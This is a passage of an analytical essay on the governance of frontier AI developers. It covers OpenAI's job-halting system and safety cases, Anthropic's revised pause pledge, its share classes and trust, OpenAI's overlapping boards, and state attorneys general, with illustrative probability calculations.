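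OpenAI went further in November with a system called Control Room. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every research job involving AI agents needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that the job is safe enough to run. Each time the job requests output from a model, the system checks that the job still has permission. The job stops receiving output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

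This lets whoever can issue the order enforce it, because researchers' own code cannot keep a stopped job running. It doesn't settle who should have that authority. If the executive responsible for a training run also approves its safety case, the only approval required comes from someone who wants the run to continue. A board could allow only people outside that executive's control to approve the largest runs, and let staff on duty stop any run without permission.

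In September, while the approval rule was still developing, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The value of such a requirement depends on what evidence reviewers will accept. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models change too much between generations for arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

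### Repealing a safety rule

A company can avoid breaking a safety rule by changing it first. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 of its policy dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

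Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone in those circumstances.

Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless competitor's has a 4 per cent chance. If the careful developer stops, it removes its own 1 per cent risk, but the competitor may gain its customers and researchers and take more risks. Stopping makes a catastrophe more likely only if it raises the competitor's risk above about 5 per cent. The effect could be that large, but it is hard to measure, and a company that would lose revenue by pausing has a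 reason to overestimate it.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worried that losing a clear point at which development had to stop could let danger increase gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. A pledge to pause only with a significant lead would require no pause in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners. Executives also have to judge how far ahead they are, which gives them room to decide that the condition is not met.

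The change ended Anthropic's obligation to pause, but its executives can still pause when they think it wise. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused work later in the year, so the headline of the newsletter Transformer's report on the change, "The end of voluntary pauses", was premature. However, an overseer who wants Anthropic to pause can no longer point to a promise that the company has broken.

OpenAI's framework contains a narrower exception for competition. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Outsiders can check OpenAI's conduct against these conditions, but OpenAI judges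 whether it has met them.

### Who should consent to a weaker rule

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, and the chief executive or a designee decides whether to adopt them. The person the framework is supposed to restrain can therefore loosen it unless the board reverses the decision. The memorandum requires OpenAI's nonprofit to notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but not before changes to the framework's thresholds.

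Anthropic's 2025 policy had stricter rules for changing the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board had to approve them after consulting the trust. The board did not need the trust's consent, so it could have approved the 2026 rewrite over the trustees' objections.

State law does not fill this gap. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can make material changes to its framework without permission, but must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with an earlier release, told Fortune (2026) that a company can adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed, as long as it does not violate it or lie about it.

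A company can also keep its stricter promises out of the document that the law enforces. OpenAI's legal framework under SB 53 is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but Not For Private Gain found that the newer document leaves out the commitment to stop developing a Critical model. OpenAI might therefore be able to drop that commitment without changing its legal framework.

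If weakening a rule requires consent, the best body to give it is one outside management that knows the evidence, gains nothing from a faster release and can refuse. This could be the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. Executives could still tighten a rule without approval, since waiting for it would only delay the protection.

One objection is that companies would make fewer promises if promises were harder to withdraw. An executive who needs the trust's consent to relax a threshold in 2028 may set a looser one in 2026. Early safety rules can also be wrong, because they rest on guesses about which capabilities will matter and which tests will detect them. A body that refused every change could leave a company running a useless test while nobody examined a new danger.

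Temporary waivers would meet part of this objection. Executives could ask the committee or the trust to suspend a rule for 60 days, publishing their reasons and how the public would be protected in the meantime. If the overseers did not renew the waiver, the old rule would return. This would give a company time to prove a sound case, while requiring a company that was only falling behind a competitor to justify the suspension again two months later.

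It can be hard to tell whether a change weakens a policy. Anthropic's rewrite added regular Risk Reports but removed the pledge to pause, so its defenders and critics could each point to a real change. Overseers should be able to accept one part of a proposal and refuse another. If executives can insist on a single vote, they can attach the repeal of a burdensome safeguard to improvements that nobody wants to reject.

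## Dividing power so that no one can act alone

A leader who needs someone else's agreement to act is under some restraint, even if nobody would ever dismiss them. Organisations create this restraint through checks and balances. A check is one body's power to block, review or undo another's act, while a balance is a division of offices or votes that prevents any single party from deciding alone. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a check on releases because it can stop a release after the chief executive approves it. A board of seven directors has a balance if it needs four votes to act and no group chose more than three of its members.

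A check fails when its holder misses a problem or is afraid to object, but a balance can fail even when everyone is alert and willing to object, if the groups that share the votes turn out to want the same thing.

### From states to companies

Montesquieu, a French judge and political writer, gave the classic account of divided power in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He thought people with power push it until they meet a limit, so one power has to be able to stop another. He wanted different bodies to make laws, carry them out and judge cases. He also separated the power to decide from the power to prevent, which is the right to annul someone else's decision. In his scheme, a king could check the legislature by rejecting laws but could not write them.

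*Federalist No. 51* (1788), which most historians attribute to James Madison, considers why officials would use such powers against each other. Madison relied on their ambition rather than their virtue, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", and he wanted each official's private interest to be tied to the powers of the office. He therefore argued that members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of another, and should not depend on them for pay. He also wanted to split the legislature, the strongest branch, into two chambers elected by different methods. This split is a balance, because neither chamber could pass a law alone.

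Madison's advice on appointment and pay applies directly to companies. A safety committee is a weak check on a chief executive who picks its members and sets their fees. Madison's point about motives is harder to apply. AI developers often look for overseers with no financial stake, so that money does not bias them, but such overseers also lose no money when they let a bad decision pass. Concern for their reputation may be their only selfish reason to object.

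Companies also lack conditions that Madison took for granted. He called a government's dependence on the people the primary control on it, and divided powers "auxiliary precautions". The people a dangerous model could harm do not elect an AI developer's directors, so control inside the company has to rely on divided powers alone. Divided powers are also easier to undo in a company, since shareholders with enough votes can rewrite its charter much faster than a country can amend its constitution. Employees can also leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country, and many at OpenAI threatened to do so after its directors dismissed Sam Altman.

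### What a second reviewer adds

Requiring two approvals stops more bad projects but also more good ones. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In their model, reviewers judge projects without knowing for certain which are good. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, as when an inventor turned down by one investor can try another.

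Suppose two reviewers judge projects independently, and each passes a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. If both must approve, a good project passes with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and a bad one with probability 0.3² = 0.09. If one approval is enough, a project fails only when both reject it, so a good one passes with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

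| Rule | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either can approve | 96% | 51% |

Requiring both reviewers to approve stops 21 percentage points more of the bad projects than using one reviewer, but also blocks 16 points more of the good ones. If 5 per cent of a developer's planned releases are dangerous, requiring both approvals is worthwhile when a dangerous release does more than about 14 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Below that level, letting either reviewer approve is better than having only one. A single reviewer is therefore never the best rule if a second review adds no expense or delay. Requiring a third approval would let through 2.7 per cent of dangerous releases and 51 per cent of safe ones, and would be worthwhile only if the harm were at least about 39 times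 the benefit.

One overseer should be able to order a halt alone. Suppose two overseers judge independently, and each recognises a dangerous training run 70 per cent of the time. They halt 91 per cent of such runs if either can give the order, but only 49 per cent if both must agree. Letting either give the order also halts more safe runs. If each overseer wrongly objects to 20 per cent of safe runs, they halt 36 per cent of them, compared with 4 per cent when both must agree. A company could limit this disruption by letting one overseer halt a run for a few days and requiring both to extend the halt.

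### Mistakes that reviewers share

These gains depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. Suppose there is an even chance that the second reviewer copies the first. The two then pass 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 19.5 per cent of bad projects and, by the same calculation, 72 per cent of good ones. Copying therefore halves both the number of bad projects the second review stops and the number of good ones it rejects.

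A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose a fifth of dangerous models have a flaw that the company's tests cannot reveal, so each reviewer passes them 80 per cent of the time, the same rate as for safe models. If each reviewer still passes 30 per cent of dangerous models overall, each must pass 17.5 per cent of the others. Together they then pass 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.175², or about 15 per cent, of all dangerous models, compared with 9 per cent if their errors were independent. The second review still lowers the share of safe models passed by 16 points, so the company rejects just as many safe models but stops fewer dangerous ones.

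This is likely to happen when a safety committee and a board read the same summary from the same team. Separate tests or access to different staff would then help more than adding a third reviewer who reads the same summary.

### Delay, deadlock and blurred responsibility

Even a perfect second reviewer takes time. Two reviews of two weeks each delay a release by four weeks if done one after the other, or by two weeks if done at the same time. However, reviewers who work at the same time cannot build on each other's findings.

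Two bodies may also disagree. When both must approve a decision, disagreement at least keeps a model from being released, but it also keeps a reckless chief executive from being dismissed. Dividing the votes on a board therefore tends to protect the person in charge, whatever the board's designers intended.

Divided power also makes it harder to know whom to blame. A reviewer may look less carefully because someone else will look too, or may pass a doubtful case and expect the other to refuse it. If this raises each reviewer's chance of passing a bad project from 30 to 55 per cent, the two together pass 0.55², or about 30 per cent, of bad projects, the same share as one careful reviewer would. A company can reduce this problem by making each reviewer record a decision and reasons before seeing the other's.

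### Anthropic's shares and board seats

Anthropic divides power among a trust, a company owned by its founders, and its other shareholders. When it listed in November 2026, it sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. The buyers have no prospect of a majority. Class N shares, which generally carry no vote, usually become Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires them.

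The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which its five trustees vote as a unit. Founder LLC, the founders' company, holds the only Class F share. The table shows how the classes divide the main decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the majority of directors | The trust, through Class T, with a possible limit on one seat |
| Choosing the other directors | Class A and Class F together; Class F has 50.1% of the vote |
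| General shareholder proposals | Class A and Class F together, in the same proportions |
| Certain limited matters | Employees also vote, through Class E |
| Dismissing the chief executive | The board |

In Anthropic's first draft of its listing documents, only the trust had special control, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's comparison of seven drafts. A later draft added Class F, the founders' share, with no expiry date.

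Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct the Class F vote alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that Founder LLC has seven members with one vote each, and that a majority normally decides, though some decisions need more. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can therefore control the result of a general shareholder vote. It adds that Benjamin Mann, who has worked at the company since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member.

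If the other six members each voted by tossing a coin, Dario Amodei's vote would decide the result only when they split three to three, which would happen 31 per cent of the time. If he and his sister Daniela always voted together, their two votes would decide the result whenever the other five split three to two, or 62.5 per cent of the time. The founders do not vote at random. Some have known each other for more than a decade, and The Straits Times notes that the seven have stayed united since they founded the company. That helps them run it, but it also makes them more likely to make the same mistake.

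If the founders cannot produce a majority, Class F generally follows the Class A vote. If 60 per cent of Class A votes favour a proposal, 60 per cent of Class F votes would also count in favour, so the other shareholders would in effect decide. Seven founders voting yes or no cannot tie, so a deadlock would normally require one of them to abstain or leave.

### Who controls the seventh seat

Press accounts disagree about how many directors the trust can choose freely. Financial Express writes that it can elect and remove a majority of the board, or at least four of the seven directors. According to the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors directly and the other shareholders elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the Associated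 Press expects the founders to control.

Anthropic's own wording can be reconciled with the Associated Press account. The cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who form a majority. The word "generally" allows for an exception, and the Associated Press describes one. The two accounts are consistent if there are four Class T seats and the trust needs the committee's consent for one of them. This is the better reading, because the cover does not state that the trust can act alone on all four.

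The membership of the nominating committee is therefore important. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but KSL reports that Anthropic is using its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. A board majority can usually change a committee's members, but the trust would need a fourth vote for that too.

### The votes needed to dismiss the chief executive

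Boards normally act by a majority of the directors present, so dismissing Anthropic's chief executive takes four votes when all seven directors attend. The table compares the two readings in a case where the trustees want a dismissal and the three directors elected by shareholders all oppose it.

| Situation | Trust freely controls four seats | Seventh seat needs the committee's consent |
| --- | --- | --- |
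| All four Class T directors agree | 4 votes, so it passes | 4 votes, so it passes |
| A director in one of the three undisputed trust seats refuses | The trust replaces them and it passes | The trust replaces them and it passes |
| The seventh director refuses | The trust replaces them and it passes | 3 votes, so it fails |
| The seventh seat is vacant | The trust fills it and it passes | 3 votes out of 6, so it fails |

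If the trust controls four seats, it can eventually dismiss the chief executive alone. With only three, it needs one more person's support, and the founders can keep the chief executive in place by denying it that support. Boston 25 News quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis making much the same point about trustees who disagree with the directors: "they may not be able to remove a majority."

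The founders alone cannot dismiss Dario Amodei either. Four of them could use Class F to vote him off the board, but he would remain chief executive until four directors dismissed him, and shareholders elect only three. Power is therefore balanced if the seventh seat needs the committee's consent, but the trust is clearly in charge if it controls four seats freely. In either case, Anthropic's chief executive is easier to remove than Elon Musk, who can veto his own dismissal, or Mark Zuckerberg, who could replace the board that dismissed him.

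Requiring two parties to agree on a dismissal protects fit chief executives but makes unfit ones harder to remove. Suppose the trust and the seventh director would each independently support dismissing an unfit chief executive 80 per cent of the time and a fit one 30 per cent of the time. If the trust could act alone, an unfit chief executive would keep the job 20 per cent of the time and a fit one would lose it 30 per cent of the time. If both had to agree, the unfit one would keep the job 36 per cent of the time and the fit one would lose it 9 per cent of the time. But a seventh director who needed the founders' approval to get the seat may be slower to act against one of them. If that director would support dismissing an unfit chief executive only 40 per cent of the time, the unfit one would keep the job 68 per cent of the time.

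### After the founders leave

Class F has no fixed expiry date, but it can end when too few founders remain. According to Libnanews, the process begins once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes the share back 450 days later, without paying for it. Closing down Founder LLC can also end Class F.

Before that happens, the founders' power may become more concentrated. Under simple majority rule, directing Class F takes four of seven founders, three of five, or two of three. If four founders left, two of the remaining three could outvote every other shareholder on general matters for as long as all three stayed. If a fifth founder then left, the last one or two might have the same power during the transition of about 18 months.

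Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders decide general matters and elect the directors the trust does not choose. The board also becomes staggered, with directors in three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. KSL describes a staggered board as an old defence against hostile takeovers and notes Anthropic's long-standing worry that AI could fall into authoritarian hands.

The staggered terms add little protection while the trust chooses most of the board, because other shareholders could not win a majority of seats however often they voted. If the trust lost that power, the terms would add about a year to the time shareholders needed to replace a majority of the board.

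### Who can change the arrangement

The power to amend a structure may matter more than any of the votes the structure allocates. When Anthropic explained the trust in 2023, it said the trustees could make most changes by agreement with the board or with shareholders. It had also included what it called failsafe provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said it included these because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong.

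*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, examines the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood in early October 2026, before the listing. According to the post, the certificate contained no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several share classes. The author inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

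The structure for the listed company includes a clearer way to overrule the trustees. According to Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on limited matters, presumably including the fate of the trust.

The trust is therefore protected from a founder majority, which cannot abolish its power alone. But at OpenAI, executives and staff, with Microsoft's help, forced the board to take Sam Altman back. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, his co-founders and employees would be among those most likely to object. Employees might only have to vote with the founders to abolish the trust's power, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign, at some risk to themselves. But if employees thought the trustees were right, they could refuse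 to join the founders, which would keep the trust in place.

Anthropic has also prepared for the possibility that the Class T share passes to a holder who does not share its mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That duty is weak protection if the new holder chooses directors who interpret the purpose loosely.

### Arguments over the design

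Anthropic argues that neither investors nor any one executive should control a company whose products could do so much good or harm. Founders who have worked on the mission from the start can resist pressure for quick profits, and trustees with no financial stake can watch the founders. The company says the provisions for losing either special share preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". An investor who bought every Class A share to push through a dangerous release would still control neither the general vote nor the majority of the board.

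The design also does not depend on one person's character. Reuters, in The Straits Times, contrasts Anthropic's plan to spread power among a group of executives with SpaceX, where power is concentrated in Musk. If one founder became reckless, the other six could direct Class F on their own and the trust's directors could vote to dismiss that founder, whereas Musk's fellow shareholders at SpaceX have neither option.

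Critics doubt the trust can do much with its share of the power. Libnanews points out that the trust does not manage the company or set its strategy, and Gadinis observes that trustees who dislike a decision have to make the effort to remove directors, which is slow if a release is days away.

Mowshowitz makes a different criticism. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust's recent appointments give this view some support. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* names three trustees: Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, comes from global health. But CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino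 Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust* reports that Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who joined in January 2026, had helped lead the state's working group on frontier models.

How serious this is depends on what the trustees need to do. Choosing an independent director requires judgement about people, which a former central banker may have in plenty, but deciding whether a director has been too trusting about safety tests requires knowledge that most of these trustees did not acquire in their careers. They could hire technical advisers, but those advisers would need access to evidence that management did not select.

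Financial pressure also limits what dividing votes can achieve. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with commitments that large needs revenue whether founders, trustees or investors control its board. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put the structure under increasing pressure. If founders and trustees both came to believe that the company could not afford a long delay, both would approve the release, and dividing power between them would not protect people outside the company.

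### The trust's record

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023 and said it would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees chose their first director, Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent, in May 2024, and their second, Reed Hastings of Netflix, a year later. Under the timetable Anthropic described in 2024, the trust could have filled three of the five board seats from November of that year. Its appointees did not become a majority until 2026, after Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, had joined.

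The trust still met the four-year promise, and there are innocent reasons for the delay. Good candidates with no conflicts of interest are scarce, and a poor director could be harder to deal with than an empty seat. But for more than a year the trust had the formal authority to choose most of the board and did not use it. If Kreps and Hastings had wanted to dismiss the chief executive in the summer of 2025, the other three directors could have outvoted them.

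The trust's appointees have since gained some influence over safety. According to KSL, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director. These positions let them ask for information and raise objections early, which may matter more in an ordinary year than the power to dismiss people.

But the majority did not last until the listing. In October 2026 one of the trust's four seats was vacant again, according to loops. That left three directors on the trust's side, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, and three on the other, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the rules then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. If that applied to a vote on his own dismissal, he could have kept his job with the support of his sister Daniela and Razavi.

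## Who oversees the overseers

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who have stopped questioning the chief executive, but the trustees might stop asking questions too. Someone would then have to notice and replace them, and that person could also fail. Philosophers call this a regress, because each answer raises the original question again. The best-known version comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked who would guard the guards themselves.

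### How much another overseer adds

The chain of overseers can be useful without being endless. Suppose each overseer does the job properly 70 per cent of the time when nobody is watching. A second overseer who does the job properly can correct only half of the first one's failures, because information gets lost on the way up. Together they succeed 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 80.5 per cent of the time. Adding a third overseer to watch the second raises this to 82.1 per cent, and an endless chain would reach only 82.4 per cent. Two overseers who were each 80 per cent reliable would succeed 88 per cent of the time, more often than the endless chain.

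On these numbers, an organisation gains more from improving its first two overseers than from adding a fourth or fifth, but it still has to decide where the chain of oversight ends.

### Four places to stop

In an ordinary company, the chain of oversight ends with the shareholders. Nobody can dismiss them, but they lose their own money if they elect bad directors, which gives them some reason to choose well. In a state, the chain ends with the citizens, who have to live under the officials they elect. Both groups tend to know little about the people they are judging, since a single vote rarely changes the result. Shareholders in an AI developer also have the wrong incentive when outsiders would bear most of the harm from a release.

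Courts are harder to pressure. Judges usually have secure posts, give their reasons in public and can be overruled on appeal. But a court acts only if somebody with the right to sue does so in time and proves the case. By then the model may have been on sale for years.

Overseers can also watch each other in a circle, where A can remove B, B can remove C and C can remove A. Everyone then answers to someone, but they may all agree not to remove each other. A greater danger arises if whoever removes an overseer also chooses the replacement. A can replace B with an ally, who can replace C with another ally, leaving nobody willing to remove A. A circle is safer if one body removes overseers and a different one appoints them.

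Publicity does not rely on any particular overseer, because staff, customers, journalists and regulators can all react to test results and board decisions that are made public. But publicity alone does not remove anyone, and companies control much of what becomes public. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law does not require companies to disclose much.

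Elections, courts and publicity work better together. Voters and judges need the facts that publicity supplies, and publicity has little effect on a determined chief executive unless voters or judges can act on it.

### Four tests of independence

Each overseer needs some independence from the people they oversee, wherever the chain of oversight ends. The answers to four questions show how independent an overseer is.

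| Test | The overseer is less independent if the people overseen |
| --- | --- |
| Who appoints? | choose the overseer or can veto the choice |
| Who pays? | control the overseer's income, or the overseer's wealth rises with theirs |
| Who informs? | decide what the overseer learns |
| Who can remove? | can end the overseer's appointment |

Passing three tests does not make up for failing the fourth. An inspector whom the state appoints and pays, and whom the company cannot dismiss, can still miss a dangerous model if managers choose every document the inspector reads. The tests also measure only whether overseers are independent of the people they oversee, so an overseer could pass all four and still be lazy or know nothing about AI.

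Stock exchanges define an independent director mostly as one without employment or financial ties to the company. A director can therefore count as independent while owing the seat to the chief executive.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, examined whether directors who may feel loyal to the chief executive monitor less. They could not observe private loyalties, so they measured co-option, the share of the board that joined after the chief executive took office. Suppose a board has ten directors, eight of them independent, and that six directors, including five of the independent ones, joined after the chief executive took office. The board is 80 per cent independent by the usual measure, but its co-option is 60 per cent, and only 30 per cent of its members are independent directors who joined before the chief executive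 took office.

Coles and colleagues found that dismissals of chief executives follow performance less closely as co-option rises. To take invented figures, boards with few co-opted directors might fire 8 per cent of chief executives after bad results and 2 per cent after good ones, while heavily co-opted boards might fire 4 and 2 per cent. The gap would shrink from 6 percentage points to 2. Pay and investment also rise with co-option, but pay does not follow performance any more closely. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive explained monitoring better than the usual count of independent directors. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2015), an association of investment professionals, the results generally hold for co-opted directors who are formally independent.

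Whether a director joined before or after the chief executive is a crude measure of the director's loyalty. Most of the board will have joined after a chief executive who has held the job for fifteen years, but that person may have lasted because they are good at it. Directors would then have less reason to act on one bad year, regardless of who appointed them.

Guo and Masulis (2015), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, came closer to showing cause and effect. Like Duchin and colleagues, they compared companies that the stock exchanges' 2003 rules forced to change with companies that already complied. Some companies had to take insiders off the committee that nominates directors, as well as add independent directors. Suppose the gap in dismissals between bad and good performers rose from 2 points to 5 at the companies that had to change, and from 4 to 5 at those that did not. The estimated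 effect of the rules would be (5 − 2) − (5 − 4) = 2 points, because the gap at the first group would probably have risen by 1 point without the rules, as it did at the second.

Those numbers are also invented, but the real comparison showed the same pattern. Forced departures became significantly more sensitive to performance at the companies that had to change. An independent nominating committee had an effect even where the board already had an independent majority, and the effect was larger where the chief executive had been on the committee.

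This is compatible with Duchin and colleagues' finding that performance did not improve on average. A board may become more willing to dismiss a chief executive after bad results without getting better at judging whether the chief executive was to blame.

Some later research supports co-opted boards. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* finds that companies with more co-opted directors produce more innovation, apparently because their managers worry less about losing their jobs over a failed experiment. Less favourably, Miah (2025) links co-opted boards to stronger takeover defences and higher pay for managers. Neither result concerns harm to outsiders. A chief executive's freedom to experiment may help a company innovate, but it is less attractive when an experiment could injure the public.

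The measure does not work well at companies whose founders still run them. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since it began, so every director arrived after him, including those chosen by the trust to restrain him. At OpenAI, Sam Altman became chief executive in 2019, and of the directors in office in November 2023, only he and Adam D'Angelo returned to the board. Guo and Masulis' finding about nominating committees applies better to these companies. Daniela Amodei sits on Anthropic's nominating committee, whose consent the trust may need to fill the seventh board seat.

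### OpenAI's two boards

Since October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, through special stock called Class N. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, the Foundation's board has the "sole" power to appoint the commercial directors while the Foundation holds this stock. The board can also remove them, but the memorandum doesn't describe that power as sole, so someone else might also be able to remove a director. The Foundation would still choose the replacement.

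The Foundation must also approve any change to the company's stated mission, any sale of material assets, any new Class N stock and, with some exceptions, any new stock that carries a vote on directors. These rights protect its power of removal from being gradually weakened. However, the Foundation's board can give up the Class N stock, and most of that board's members are also directors of the company that the stock controls.

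The overlap between the two boards is the main weakness of the arrangement. Bret Taylor chairs both. Asianet Newsable reported that in July 2026, ahead of a possible stock-market listing, OpenAI added two bankers as directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of Bank of New York Mellon, and that Vince would chair the audit committee. According to a headline on the Danish version of the OpenAI Foundation's website, they are joining OpenAI's boards, in the plural.

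Suppose the Foundation had ten directors and eight of them also sat on the commercial board. Removing a commercial director would take six votes. The two outside directors would need four of the other eight to vote against a colleague, quite possibly over a decision that all eight had approved as commercial directors. The Foundation would formally hold the power to appoint and remove commercial directors, but in practice they would be overseeing themselves.

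The Foundation's 26 per cent stake in the company also weakens its independence, because every $100 billion added to the company's value makes the Foundation $26 billion richer. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." On safety questions, the commercial directors and the safety committee must ignore shareholders' financial interests. But the Foundation is a shareholder and spends its money on charity, so a director could come to believe that a profitable release serves the mission by paying for grants.

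The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen therefore went too far when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, has since testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model. Neither example shows that directors who sit on both boards would remove one of their own.

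One argument for some overlap is that directors who attend commercial meetings learn things a separate board might never hear. The directors of 2023 suffered badly from not being told such things. With complete separation, the Foundation could have every formal power but too little information to know when to use it.

### Two directors on one board

The states settled on a compromise in which a few directors serve only the Foundation but still get the company's information. Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, is the first of these directors. The chair of the safety committee cannot sit on the commercial board but can attend all meetings of that board and its committees. The chair also receives the information that commercial directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security.

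This arrangement improves on the committee that Kolter joined in 2024. According to OpenAI's announcement of his appointment, its members then included Taylor and Sam Altman, so the chief executive was helping to oversee his own safety decisions. The arrangement also improves on 2023, although a right to see what directors see is only as useful as the papers executives send them. The rule covers only the chair, so other committee members can sit on the commercial board. California's memorandum also does not prevent the Foundation's board from replacing Kolter as chair with another director who meets the same condition.

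The second, Paul Christiano, joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee on 9 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the commercial board, but the OpenAI Foundation's announcement lists him as only a non-voting observer there. The announcement is the better source for his title, and Stokel-Walker's later account agrees with it.

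Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models. He will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the government from an adviser who might favour his own company or mark down its competitors, but it also means the government's evaluators lose one of their most experienced colleagues for the work he knows best.

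Christiano's independence from OpenAI is harder to judge. He led alignment research there from 2017 to 2021, so he knows the subject and many of the people. He was also one of the first trustees at Anthropic, which suggests that both companies consider few people qualified. A commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* argued that affiliation with OpenAI had led safety researchers "to behave in low-integrity ways", including Christiano and the commenter. The commenter expected him to be less candid about the company from then on. The Foundation calls him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. His votes and public statements over the next few years will be better evidence of his independence than either description.

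Christiano's appointment also helped OpenAI meet a deadline. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the commercial board within a year of the restructuring, and he joined seven weeks before that year ended. California's wording differs slightly, requiring "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano counts if "current" refers to the deadline, but not if it refers to October 2025, when the parties signed. In that case, another director would have had to leave the commercial board.

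### What the attorneys general can do

Both states had a say because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation that holds charitable assets in California. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). But only Delaware's voters elect its attorney general, and the state has about a million people.

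The attorneys general of Delaware and California have already influenced who controls OpenAI. The company first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. After she and Rob Bonta of California pressed the company, it proposed a structure that left the nonprofit in charge. Few other outsiders have had as much influence over who can dismiss an AI developer's directors.

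California's memorandum also gives Bonta's office several ways to keep watching:

- Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its own Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
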